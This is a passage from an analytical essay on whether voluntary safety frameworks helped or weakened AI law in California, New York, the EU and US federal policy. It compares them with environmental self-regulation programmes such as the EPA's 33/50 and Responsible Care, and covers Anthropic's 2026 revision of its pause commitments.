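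Disasters add to this bias. Bhopal and Cambridge Analytica are famous because they made people angry, and voluntary restraint should be least likely to forestall a law when the public is angry. A voluntary code on a dull subject might do much better. American film ratings may be a lasting success, since studios have run them since 1968 and Congress has never replaced them with a compulsory system, though courts would probably have struck one down as a limit on free speech.

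Other selection biases have the opposite effect and make self-regulation look powerful. Campaigners often cite online privacy because no federal law followed. Writers also tend to ignore codes that had no political effect, such as those that firms adopted to get free technical advice. The four cases are therefore good evidence of what can happen, but not of how often it happens.

A better study would choose programmes at random from a list before looking at what happened to the law. The list could be long, since Prakash reports that by the early 2000s the EPA had sponsored more than 40 voluntary programmes, the European Union had more than 300 environmental agreements, and Japan had about 30,000 local ones. A researcher could check which laws officials were considering when each programme began, then follow similar proposals in places without a programme. Most of the sampled programmes would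 be obscure, so they would include some little-noticed successes that a study of famous cases would miss.

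## How AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks entered the law

Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York's version takes effect in January 2027. In the European Union, most of the leading Western developers have signed a code of practice that also calls for a framework. Companies wrote the first of these frameworks voluntarily in 2023, so the laws clearly borrowed from that practice. It is harder to say whether the practice made the laws easier to pass, and the practice may also have kept them weak.

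*Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine state bills, codes and proposals up to June 2026. It finds that the most demanding bills failed, while "more modest approaches that mirror industrial practice have become law". This matches the theoretical prediction that voluntary restraint makes a weak bill more likely to pass and a strong one less likely. But companies also lobbied against the demanding bills, and that lobbying could have produced the same pattern.

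### From promises to statutes

In the White House commitments of July 2023, companies promised to test models before release, protect model weights and share information about risks with governments. Three months later President Biden signed an executive order that made some information-sharing mandatory. Technology groups threatened to challenge the order, according to the news site NOTUS, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. The order had applied to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and most of the state bills that CSIS compared use the same threshold.

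The Seoul commitments of May 2024 went further. Companies agreed to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also agreed to publish their frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from Paris, lists new or updated frameworks from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates. California's legislators could therefore look at about a dozen frameworks in 2025, whereas a year earlier only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among the leading developers had one.

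State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main bills on frontier AI. The legislature passed the first, SB 1047, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month. Newsom then commissioned a report from a group of experts, who recommended in June 2025 that the state focus on transparency, outside evaluation and protection for whistleblowers. Newsom signed the second bill, SB 53, which was much less strict, in September 2025.

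New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. That version would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's SB 53, and the final text has no such ban. Like the main duties in SB 53, it applies to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. It sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

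The European Union passed its law before most companies had a framework. The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these broad duties. Companies don't have to sign the code, but those that refuse must show that they comply with the act in some other way. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under the act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

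### What the laws kept and what they dropped

SB 1047 would have required developers, before training a model, to write a safety protocol, secure the model and be able to shut it down completely. It would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The bill would also have placed duties on companies that rent out large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have found the bill too burdensome.

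SB 53 requires a large developer to explain its own approach to safety in a framework. The framework must describe how the company sets capability thresholds, tests its models, reduces risks, protects model weights and decides whether to release a model. The law does not specify what the thresholds should be.

| Provision | Company frameworks | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|---|
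| Published safety framework | Twelve companies by December 2025 | Required | Required |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Nine of the twelve | Developer must assess the risk of critical harm before release | Company chooses them and describes them |
| Halting when the risk is too high | Eight of the twelve give conditions | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Only if the company's own framework promises it |
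| Ability to shut a model down fully | Not standard | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Some companies, by choice | Required every year | Company discloses whether it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports to the state | Not standard | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Some internal channels | Required | Required |
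| Checks on customers of computing clusters | None | Required | Not required |
| Penalty | Bad publicity | Up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations | Up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53 is weaker than voluntary practice in one important way, because it does not require large developers to set conditions for halting development. The Seoul commitments and most of the twelve frameworks include such conditions. Under SB 53, a promise to halt is enforceable only while it remains in the company's framework. A company can delete the promise without anyone's permission, but must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

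This gives companies a reason to promise less. Since SB 53, a company that breaks an ambitious promise risks a fine as well as embarrassment. The $1 million fine is less than a day's revenue for even the smallest company that the main duties cover, but a finding that a company broke the law could also hurt it with customers and in lawsuits. That may be why OpenAI keeps its legal compliance document separate from its more ambitious one, although it may simply have found two documents clearer.

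The European code is more demanding than the American laws. Signatories must set a limit in advance on the risk they will accept and use it to decide whether to go ahead with a model. They must also bring in outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. The code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which those laws leave out.

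The European code came a year after the law, the kind of delay that Lutz and colleagues warned about. Researchers at Oxford University found that the code had a great deal in common with companies' existing frameworks, according to CSIS. But the drafters added outside evaluation, although companies complained that this exceeded the AI Act. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the drafting groups, insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

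### Whether practice helped the bills or limited them

California's legislature passed SB 1047 three months after companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the commitments did not persuade most legislators that a strict law was unnecessary. In his veto message, Governor Newsom did not treat them as sufficient either. He agreed that developers must adopt safety protocols, but objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", and ignored how risky each use of a model was. This is evidence against the simplest version of forestalling, in which a voluntary programme removes the demand for a law.

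The best evidence that voluntary practice helped SB 53 is in the bill's opening findings, which state that major developers have already adopted published frameworks as a best practice, but that their reporting is not consistent enough to protect the public. The sponsors argued that the rule was feasible because companies already followed the practice, and necessary because they did so inconsistently, which fits the signalling theory.

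The frameworks may not be why Newsom signed the new bill, because several other things had changed since he vetoed the earlier one. He had received the report he commissioned, the bill no longer allowed the state to block a release, and Congress had dropped a proposal to ban state AI laws for ten years. The new bill would probably have been easier to sign even if no more companies had published frameworks.

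Other evidence also suggests that the bills' limits followed company preferences. Wiener added compulsory outside audits to SB 53 in July 2025, but legislators removed them before the final vote. New York's bill also began with an outside audit requirement, which was removed after fierce opposition. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes SB 1047's full shutdown requirement.

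SB 53 requires roughly what companies were already doing. Legislators may have copied company practice, or companies may have fought off everything else. The exceptions help to distinguish these explanations. SB 53 does not require companies to halt development, although they had already promised to do so in some circumstances. It does require them to report incidents to a state agency, which they did not routinely do before. The law includes several duties that cost little and leave release decisions with the company, but none that would let an official or auditor delay a release. Companies' willingness to accept a duty therefore explains the law better than their existing practice does.

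New York does not fit this reading perfectly, because its legislators removed protections for whistleblowers, which CSIS describes as effective and cheap. Companies may object to a cheap rule for other reasons, such as the risk that employees reveal secrets, or the legislators may have dropped the protections as part of a wider bargain.

The limits also differ from state to state. Illinois's SB 315, which CSIS described in June 2026 as recently approved, requires outside evaluation. Legislators in California and Illinois were dealing with the same companies and the same frameworks, so company practice alone cannot explain why only Illinois kept the audits. The later date may have helped, because by then METR had shown that outside evaluation was possible by completing a pilot assessment inside four large developers. Political differences between the states may have mattered just as much.

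Federal law could turn a modest state standard into a legal maximum. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed a national law built from recent and pending state laws, an approach that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) describes as "reverse federalism". OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* counts the White House commitments among the existing building blocks. The same week, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft bill to create a federal framework and temporarily override certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). If such a bill passed, a practice that companies began voluntarily and states later wrote into law would become a national rule that states could not exceed, at least for a time. The override might include Illinois's audit requirement.

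A voluntary framework can also have legal consequences in a state that never passes an AI law. Wildeford, drawing on work by the researchers Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, explains that courts often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. If most developers check whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon before releasing the model, a developer that skipped the test would find it harder to convince a court that it had taken reasonable care. Courts make this judgment only after someone has suffered harm and sued, so it is a poor substitute for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

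### The 2023 dispute over Responsible Scaling Policies

Soon after Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, AI safety researchers began arguing about whether such policies would lead to regulation or take its place. People on both sides wanted binding rules but disagreed about how governments would react to a voluntary policy.

Paul Christiano, who founded the research organisation from which METR grew, defended the policies in an essay, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*. He thought they could not replace regulation because some developers would never adopt them, nobody would oversee them properly, and the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. But he expected them to make effective regulation more likely, and said he would have serious reservations about them if he thought they made it less likely.

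His case assumes that governments find it easier to require something that a few companies already do, and that outsiders use published policies to press for better ones. Without that pressure, a law may copy a policy while it is still weak.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a related argument in *We're Not Ready*, where he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. He would have preferred a worldwide pause in development but did not think that was an option. He saw voluntary safety policies as a compromise between people who disagreed about how dangerous AI was. Someone who doubts that a model will ever help a novice make a biological weapon can still agree to stop if tests show that it does. Karnofsky recognised that policymakers might treat the policies as sufficient, but thought supporters could manage that risk by saying clearly that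 the policies were not enough.

Siméon Campos, who founded SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, replied with *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*. He argued that Anthropic's policy lacked basic elements of risk management in other industries, such as a stated level of acceptable risk. He also thought the name made the policy sound more adequate than it was. Ahead of the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, the campaign group ControlAI similarly argued that "responsible scaling" would let companies keep racing.

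The critics argue that policymakers have limited time and expertise, so they may not notice that a policy is weak, and that they may stop looking for a better one once they have something that looks like a solution. A bad policy could then be worse than none, because it would use up the political attention that might have produced a law. The experiments on public opinion give this argument only modest support.

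Christiano and Karnofsky were right that voluntary policies could become a basis for law. Within six weeks of Anthropic publishing the first such policy, the British government had put "responsible capability scaling" on a list of practices it wanted companies to adopt. The Seoul commitments spread the idea to other companies, and Newsom signed SB 53 two years after Anthropic's policy. The critics' strongest prediction, that voluntary policies would replace regulation, was wrong in California, New York and the European Union.

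But the critics were largely right about the content of the American laws. SB 53 doesn't set a level of acceptable risk, the element Campos had complained was missing. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as the "minimum common denominator" among the people and companies involved. Christiano had said the public should demand more than companies volunteered, but American law demands less on the central question of when to stop. The European code comes closer to what both sides wanted because it requires signatories to state how much risk they will accept, though they choose the level themselves.

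None of this settles whether the policies helped. Supporters can argue that without them there would have been no American law at all, and critics that the law would have been stronger. Some people were considering stronger rules before the policies existed, and in 2023 OpenAI called for licences for the most powerful models. By 2026 federal policy had turned against regulation. Responsible Scaling Policies may have contributed to that change by offering a milder alternative, but competition with China and the 2024 election are more obvious causes.

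The speed of AI progress was a further worry. Wildeford compares AI with aviation, where airlines adopted safety practices voluntarily and regulators later built on them, but points out that aviation had decades to do this. Just over two years passed between the first AI policy and the start of SB 53, which was fast for legislation but still too slow for the next problem. In April 2026, three months after the law took effect, Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. SB 53 gave California no power to review such a model before release, and the federal government had no law of its own.

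### The 2026 executive order

Mythos led the Trump administration to consider compulsory review for the first time. According to CSIS, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which powerful models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe". The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is much less demanding.

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* directs agencies to develop classified tests of how well a frontier model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency will use these tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies must also work with developers to design a voluntary framework. Under that framework, a developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other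 trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Under one clause, the section does not authorise "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called the cut to that period the industry's latest victory in its effort to avert heavier federal oversight. The legal publication Lawfare attributes the clause on licensing to a fear that voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the final order.

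Whether the order took the place of a statute depends partly on what would have happened otherwise. Hassett had described a compulsory executive review, so the voluntary scheme most clearly took the place of a stricter order. Biden's 2023 order had shown that a president could impose some duties on developers without Congress, and that the next president could remove them in a day. A statute would have lasted longer, but the administration had opposed AI regulation since taking office and might not have supported one.

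The administration presented cooperation as an alternative to law. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. At the event the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up:

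- monitoring of a model's capabilities and alignment, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. But the accord's text also acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden similarly suggests that the June order's voluntary framework could become a foundation for more substantial federal oversight.

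State legislatures took up compulsory outside audits before the six companies agreed to them. California and New York considered requiring audits but dropped the idea in 2025. Illinois had approved a requirement by June 2026, months before the companies signed the accord. The companies may have accepted audits partly because they expected more states to require them. If so, Illinois would have contributed as much as the companies to any future federal audit law.

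The most common objection to a voluntary scheme is that companies can stay out. Just Security, another legal publication, argues that such a scheme cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound". That developer may also be the one that most needs review. There are few enough frontier developers that the government can talk to each of them, but a new competitor could release a dangerous model without joining the scheme.

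It soon became less clear that participation was voluntary. On 12 June the government used export controls to stop anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this forced both models out of public access and turned the framework into licensing that is "voluntary" in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, reaches much the same conclusion and adds that OpenAI appeared to be limiting its GPT-5.6 model to a small set of US companies at the government's request.

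If these accounts are right, officials can quickly punish companies under this scheme, which they can't do under most voluntary programmes. In Glachant's model, the punishment is a law. Here the government already had export controls and did not need Congress to pass a law, so a developer that refused to cooperate could lose much of its market within days.

The same power may make a statute less likely, because officials get access to models without having to negotiate with Congress, and companies avoid fixed duties and public penalties. Hansen warned about this kind of deal between regulator and industry. But companies can't predict what officials will ask for, so some might eventually prefer a statute with clear limits. In that case, the voluntary scheme would have been a step towards law.

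The public knows much less about this scheme than it would about a statute. The administration finished the framework in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, Conner (2026) still could not tell in mid-October which models the framework covered or whether developers could share those models with other governments. Without the text, legislators can't easily judge whether the framework makes a law unnecessary.

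### What would have happened without the frameworks

Nobody can observe what California would have done if companies had never published frameworks, so any estimate of the frameworks' effect is a guess, and small changes in the assumptions can change it a lot. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strict law would prevent 10 units of harm and a weak law 2. Without voluntary frameworks, a state has a 10% chance of passing the strict law and a 20% chance of passing the weak one, so on average it prevents 1.4 units of harm.

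Suppose frameworks raise the chance of the weak law to 60%. If they also reduce the chance of the strict law to 4%, the average rises to 1.6 and the frameworks helped. If they reduce it to 1%, the average falls to 1.3 and they did harm. No one can measure a difference of three percentage points in the chance of a law that didn't pass, so people who agree on everything that happened in California could still reasonably disagree about whether the frameworks helped.

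In California, committee staff write an analysis of a bill before most votes, summarising the arguments on each side. Comparing the analyses of SB 53 from before and after legislators removed the audit requirement might show why they removed it, which could narrow the disagreement. Voluntary practice probably weakened the bill if staff or legislators wrote that companies were already hiring outside evaluators, but probably didn't if they cited the cost of audits or a shortage of qualified auditors.

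Letters from companies would also help, particularly if a company cited its own framework as a reason to remove a clause and the clause was then removed. At the federal level, the most useful documents would be the 90-day draft of the executive order, the unpublished framework and any statement by a member of Congress that the order or the accord made a bill less urgent. If a legislator supported compulsory review in May 2026 and opposed it after the order in June, that change would be much better evidence of forestalling than opposition from a legislator who had always been against it.

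Even these documents record only the reasons people were willing to give. A governor who vetoes a bill because of pressure from donors is unlikely to say so, and a legislator who has given in to lobbyists may praise the industry's good practice instead. A reference to company practice in private notes or early drafts would therefore be more convincing than one in a speech.

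## Whether voluntary programmes make regulation work better or worse

Officials have to find out which firms are breaking the law, often with few staff and less technical knowledge than the firms have. A voluntary programme can help by improving firms' conduct, which leaves fewer violations to find. Officials may also inspect members less often, and members may share information that only they have.

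Most of the evidence comes from environmental programmes. These have usually changed companies' conduct only slightly, though members of one large American programme faced noticeably fewer inspections. Programmes have done better where officials checked companies' claims and could impose rules if voluntary action failed. AI companies made their promises with little official checking and little threat of such rules. By mid-2026, four leading developers had weakened the most demanding promise, which was to pause when the risks are too high.

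### What firms do after they join

In 2000 Andrew King and Michael Lenox published a well-known test of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's code. They compared the toxic emissions of members and non-members between 1987 and 1996, allowing for differences in size and in what the firms made. Members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly. Firms that were dirtier than others in the same line of business were more likely to join.

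King and Lenox blamed the lack of penalties. A firm could benefit from the code's good reputation without changing anything, and the industry association did not yet require outside audits. The association later made outside certification compulsory, so the result applies to the early programme and to others without such checks. Most AI commitments have also lacked them.

The evidence on the 33/50 programme is more favourable but disputed. In 1991 the EPA began asking companies to cut releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 firms, and 1,294 joined. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) reports that members' releases fell by 59% between 1990 and 1996, while those of other firms fell by 43%. The programme may have caused the 16-point difference, or members might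 have cut more even without it.

Researchers who tried to separate these explanations got very different answers. *Motivating Without Mandates* (Coglianese and Nash, 2016) reviews several of their studies. Madhu Khanna and Lisa Damon credited the programme with a cut of about 28% in its first three years. Martina Vidovic and Neha Khanna found that firms had made most of the cuts before it began. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran found that the benefit in the chemical industry disappeared when two ozone-depleting chemicals were excluded from the data. Firms had to phase out both chemicals under an international treaty.

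Innes and Sam estimated the largest effect, a cut of more than 45% from members' 1990 emissions. They found that at least 70% of this effect came in 1992, the first full year. New equipment usually takes longer than that to plan and install, so some firms had probably decided on their cuts before they joined. But members had cut their releases by only 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for non-members, which is evidence against the idea that firms joined to get credit for earlier work.

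The EPA had also announced plans to regulate most of the 17 chemicals, as Coglianese and Nash point out. Some of the cuts may therefore have been early compliance with rules that firms expected.

Other programmes did less. The EPA's Climate Wise programme affected companies' behaviour for one or two years at most. Participants in a federal register of greenhouse gas cuts reported reductions while their total emissions rose. Factories with ISO 14001 certification complied better, but on average they spent only about one week less out of compliance. Coglianese and Nash conclude that voluntary programmes are at best a modest supplement to regulation, and work best when officials verify members' claims and a compulsory rule is a real possibility.

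In a 2010 study, Jodi Short and Michael Toffel examined when firms keep their promises to police themselves. They looked at American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had made such a promise to the EPA. Sites that had promised were more likely to follow through if regulators closely watched them and their competitors. They were less likely to if they had promised under an explicit threat of penalties or had a poor record of obeying the law.

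The finding about threats is compatible with the evidence that regulatory threat makes programmes work better, because the two involve different kinds of threat. An industry that expects a new rule can avoid it only by improving, whereas a single firm facing punishment can end the case by making a promise and then do as little as possible. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation could not replace ordinary enforcement. If so, officials who inspect a firm less because it has joined a programme may remove the pressure that makes the programme work.

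### Fewer inspections for members

The EPA described 33/50 as "enforcement neutral", meaning that companies that joined would get no relief from normal enforcement. Innes and Sam checked this using records of Clean Air Act inspections between 1989 and 1995 at 1,257 plants belonging to 319 firms.

| Plants | Inspected in a given year, 1989–91 | Inspected in a given year, 1992–95 | Faced enforcement action in a given year, 1989–91 | Faced enforcement action in a given year, 1992–95 |
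|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 32.3% | 30.2% | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Non-members | 25.4% | 28.2% | 6.1% | 10.6% |

These raw figures don't account for members being much larger. After adjusting for size, past violations, location and other differences, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 membership had reduced a plant's chance of an inspection by 26%, and its chance of an enforcement action by 44%. Enforcement actions ranged from a notice of violation to criminal charges. Using a second model, for the number of inspections rather than the chance of having any, they estimated a reduction of 37%.

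Firms seem to have expected this. Membership was worth most to companies that officials were already watching, and a company that had faced an enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 was about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

Inspecting members of a voluntary programme less often can be a sensible use of staff. Suppose an agency can make 100 inspections a year and splits them equally between members and non-members. If inspectors find a violation on 10% of visits to members and 20% of visits to non-members, they find 15 in all. Moving 20 visits from members to non-members raises the total to 17. But if members are just as likely as non-members to break the law, moving visits would not uncover more violations, and members may become careless once they notice that inspectors come less often.

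Innes and Sam favour the first interpretation. In the theory they tested, a firm that joins invests in audits and cleaner technology. These investments make it cheaper for the firm to obey the law, so officials can safely relax enforcement. Innes and Sam see the lighter enforcement as an unofficial reward that persuaded firms to invest.

But their own figures suggest that lower pollution explains little of the relief. They estimated that members' lower releases reduced inspections by about 6%, on top of the 37%. The choice of chemicals is also a problem for the efficiency argument, because members promised to cut 17 chemicals that the law mostly did not limit, while inspectors were checking whether plants obeyed limits on other pollutants. A factory could cut its use of a toxic solvent and still release too much soot. To show that the relief was efficient, researchers would need to know what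 inspectors would have found on the visits they did not make.

The evidence from other programmes is mixed. In 2011 Toffel and Short found that the EPA shifted enforcement away from companies that reported their own violations and promised to police themselves. These companies then improved their compliance, so the relief appeared justified. The EPA's Performance Track, which was meant for environmental leaders, openly offered members a low priority for routine inspections. According to Coglianese and Nash, the agency's inspector general found that some members had more violations and toxic releases than the average for their sector, and that many had not kept their commitments.

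Mexico's Clean Industry Program offered relief from inspections more safely, because factories had to fix their violations first. A factory hired an outside auditor to find the violations, agreed a plan with the government to fix them, and was spared inspections for two years once it had completed the plan. The programme attracted many large, dirty plants that had been fined before. After the two years, members were as likely to be fined as non-members, which may be a success if they would otherwise have been fined more often.

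The European Commission has offered companies that sign its AI code of practice a lighter administrative burden than companies that comply with the AI Act in another way. This makes sense if signing predicts good conduct. At first, though, officials know only that a company was willing to sign, and there are too few frontier developers for them to learn much by comparing the average conduct of signatories and non-signatories. They would do better to base any relief on what an outside evaluator finds inside the company.

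### Regulators who depend on the industry

In 2017 McCarty, a political scientist at Princeton, published a model of regulation in complex fields, *The Regulation and Self-Regulation of a Complex Industry*. In the model, officials find it hard to build up their own expertise and depend on the firms they regulate for information. As complexity increases, policy moves towards what the industry wants. A legislature that foresees this may prefer to let the industry regulate itself.

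An example shows why officials might accept biased advice. Suppose the right strictness for a rule is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and only the industry knows the right value. If the agency guesses 5, it will be wrong by 2.5 on average. If the industry always recommends a rule 2 points too weak, the agency does better to follow that advice, because it will be wrong by only 2, but if the recommendation is 4 points too weak, the agency does better to guess.

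If the agency hires experts and cuts its own average error to 1, it can ignore the industry even when the bias is only 2. Expertise is harder to acquire in a complex field, so officials there have to accept more bias, even if they aren't corrupt or hoping for a job in the industry.

Voluntary programmes can reduce officials' dependence on companies for information if companies publish test results and let outsiders repeat the tests, because officials can then check the results. The programmes can deepen that dependence if companies supply only the definitions and thresholds, because officials may then build a law around categories that suit the companies and find it hard to think of others.

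California has tried to use the industry's knowledge without simply trusting its claims. Under SB 53, companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies check their claims, according to the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026). The law is meant partly to produce evidence for later laws. But the report also recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents, so public checking is still the weaker part of the arrangement.

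A state that wants its own experts has to compete for them with the companies it regulates, and the report's list of contributors shows how few people have the relevant expertise. One of the report's writers has since moved to Anthropic and one of its advisers to OpenAI. Another writer now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under the law.

McCarty's model assumes that the industry knows what the agency needs to know, but AI companies are often unsure themselves. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that its capability thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and by the time such trials finished,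 more powerful models were available. Making companies disclose everything they know would not solve this problem, so governments would also have to pay for research that no company has done.

### How AI companies scored on their promises

Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is the closest AI equivalent to the research on 33/50. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, using evidence published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

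OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%.

Companies did best on promises that were easy or did not apply to them. The average score for marking AI-generated sound and images was 92%, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically. The average score for promises to reward outsiders for reporting flaws was 34%, and half the companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

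The scores are weak evidence of whether signing changed what companies did. A company could score high by publishing what it was already doing, or low after making large improvements in secret. American factories had to report their toxic releases every year, whether or not they joined 33/50, so researchers could compare members with other firms before and after the programme began. Nobody has a similar record of how carefully each AI company tested its models before July 2023.

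### Why developers weakened their promises to pause

Companies can also withdraw their promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when their models approached dangerous thresholds. Seven outside reviewers had graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to 3 June. They noted that OpenAI's updated framework allowed it to adjust its requirements depending on what competitors did, and that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework.

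Axios cautions in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on AI and that several reviewers share its concerns. This is a good reason for caution about the grades, which depend on judgment. It matters less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published policy.

Anthropic's change is the best documented. Under its first policy, it would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit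 to following them unilaterally".

The new policy still contains promises to delay, but they depend on competitors. The promises apply only to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
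| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| Several companies are close together and at least one is careless | No promise to delay |

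The policy doesn't include the last row, but it follows from the conditions in the first two rows. It describes the situation in which a pause would hurt Anthropic most, which is arguably also the most likely one.

Anthropic gave several reasons. If a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic's thresholds were too ambiguous to persuade others that the danger was real. No single company could achieve some of the safeguards it expected to need, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which the research organisation RAND considers currently impossible. The political climate had also turned against regulation.

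The first reason is the free-riding problem that also limits voluntary cuts in pollution. It is a serious argument, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too. Part of what changed was that the help Anthropic had counted on did not arrive. It had hoped that governments would see the danger and coordinate safeguards by the time its models reached the higher levels, but it says that federal action on safety has moved slowly. Its voluntary commitment to pause was therefore partly a bet that regulation would come, and the company changed the terms before it had to meet the most expensive part.

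Critics replied that a promise is useful only if it holds when keeping it becomes expensive. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that a member of Anthropic's board defended the more flexible policy as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". But the purpose of tying oneself to a mast is to avoid acting on a later change of mind. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the matter closely believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises worthless. One Future of Life Institute reviewer judged that the retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

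Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the change was not a breach in the sense of breaking a rule in force at the time. It still damaged trust, because other companies and governments had treated the policy as a model and now know that a company can remove such a policy's central commitment before ever having to act on it.

The new version of Anthropic's policy has stricter rules on reporting and outside review. Anthropic must publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It must get a public outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important details. About once a year, a third party will check whether the company followed the policy's procedures. Regulators may learn more from these reports than from a pause that never happened, but the reports do not oblige the company to stop.

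Anthropic says the old policy affected its conduct while the policy was in force. To meet its own standard for models that might help someone make chemical or biological weapons, the company built filters that block dangerous requests and answers, and began using them in May 2025. It considers the cost reasonable. This fits the environmental evidence, in which firms made affordable improvements and avoided expensive ones.

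### Pledges with a penalty

Voluntary promises can work in theory even in a race. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han and colleagues, 2021) models developers who compete to be first with a new technology and can take precautions or skip them to move faster. Punishing everyone who takes risks can backfire, because some risks are worth taking. In the model, developers instead choose whether to make a binding pledge to act safely, and only those that break their pledge are penalised, by an institution or by one another. This led to good outcomes for society in every short race Han and colleagues considered.

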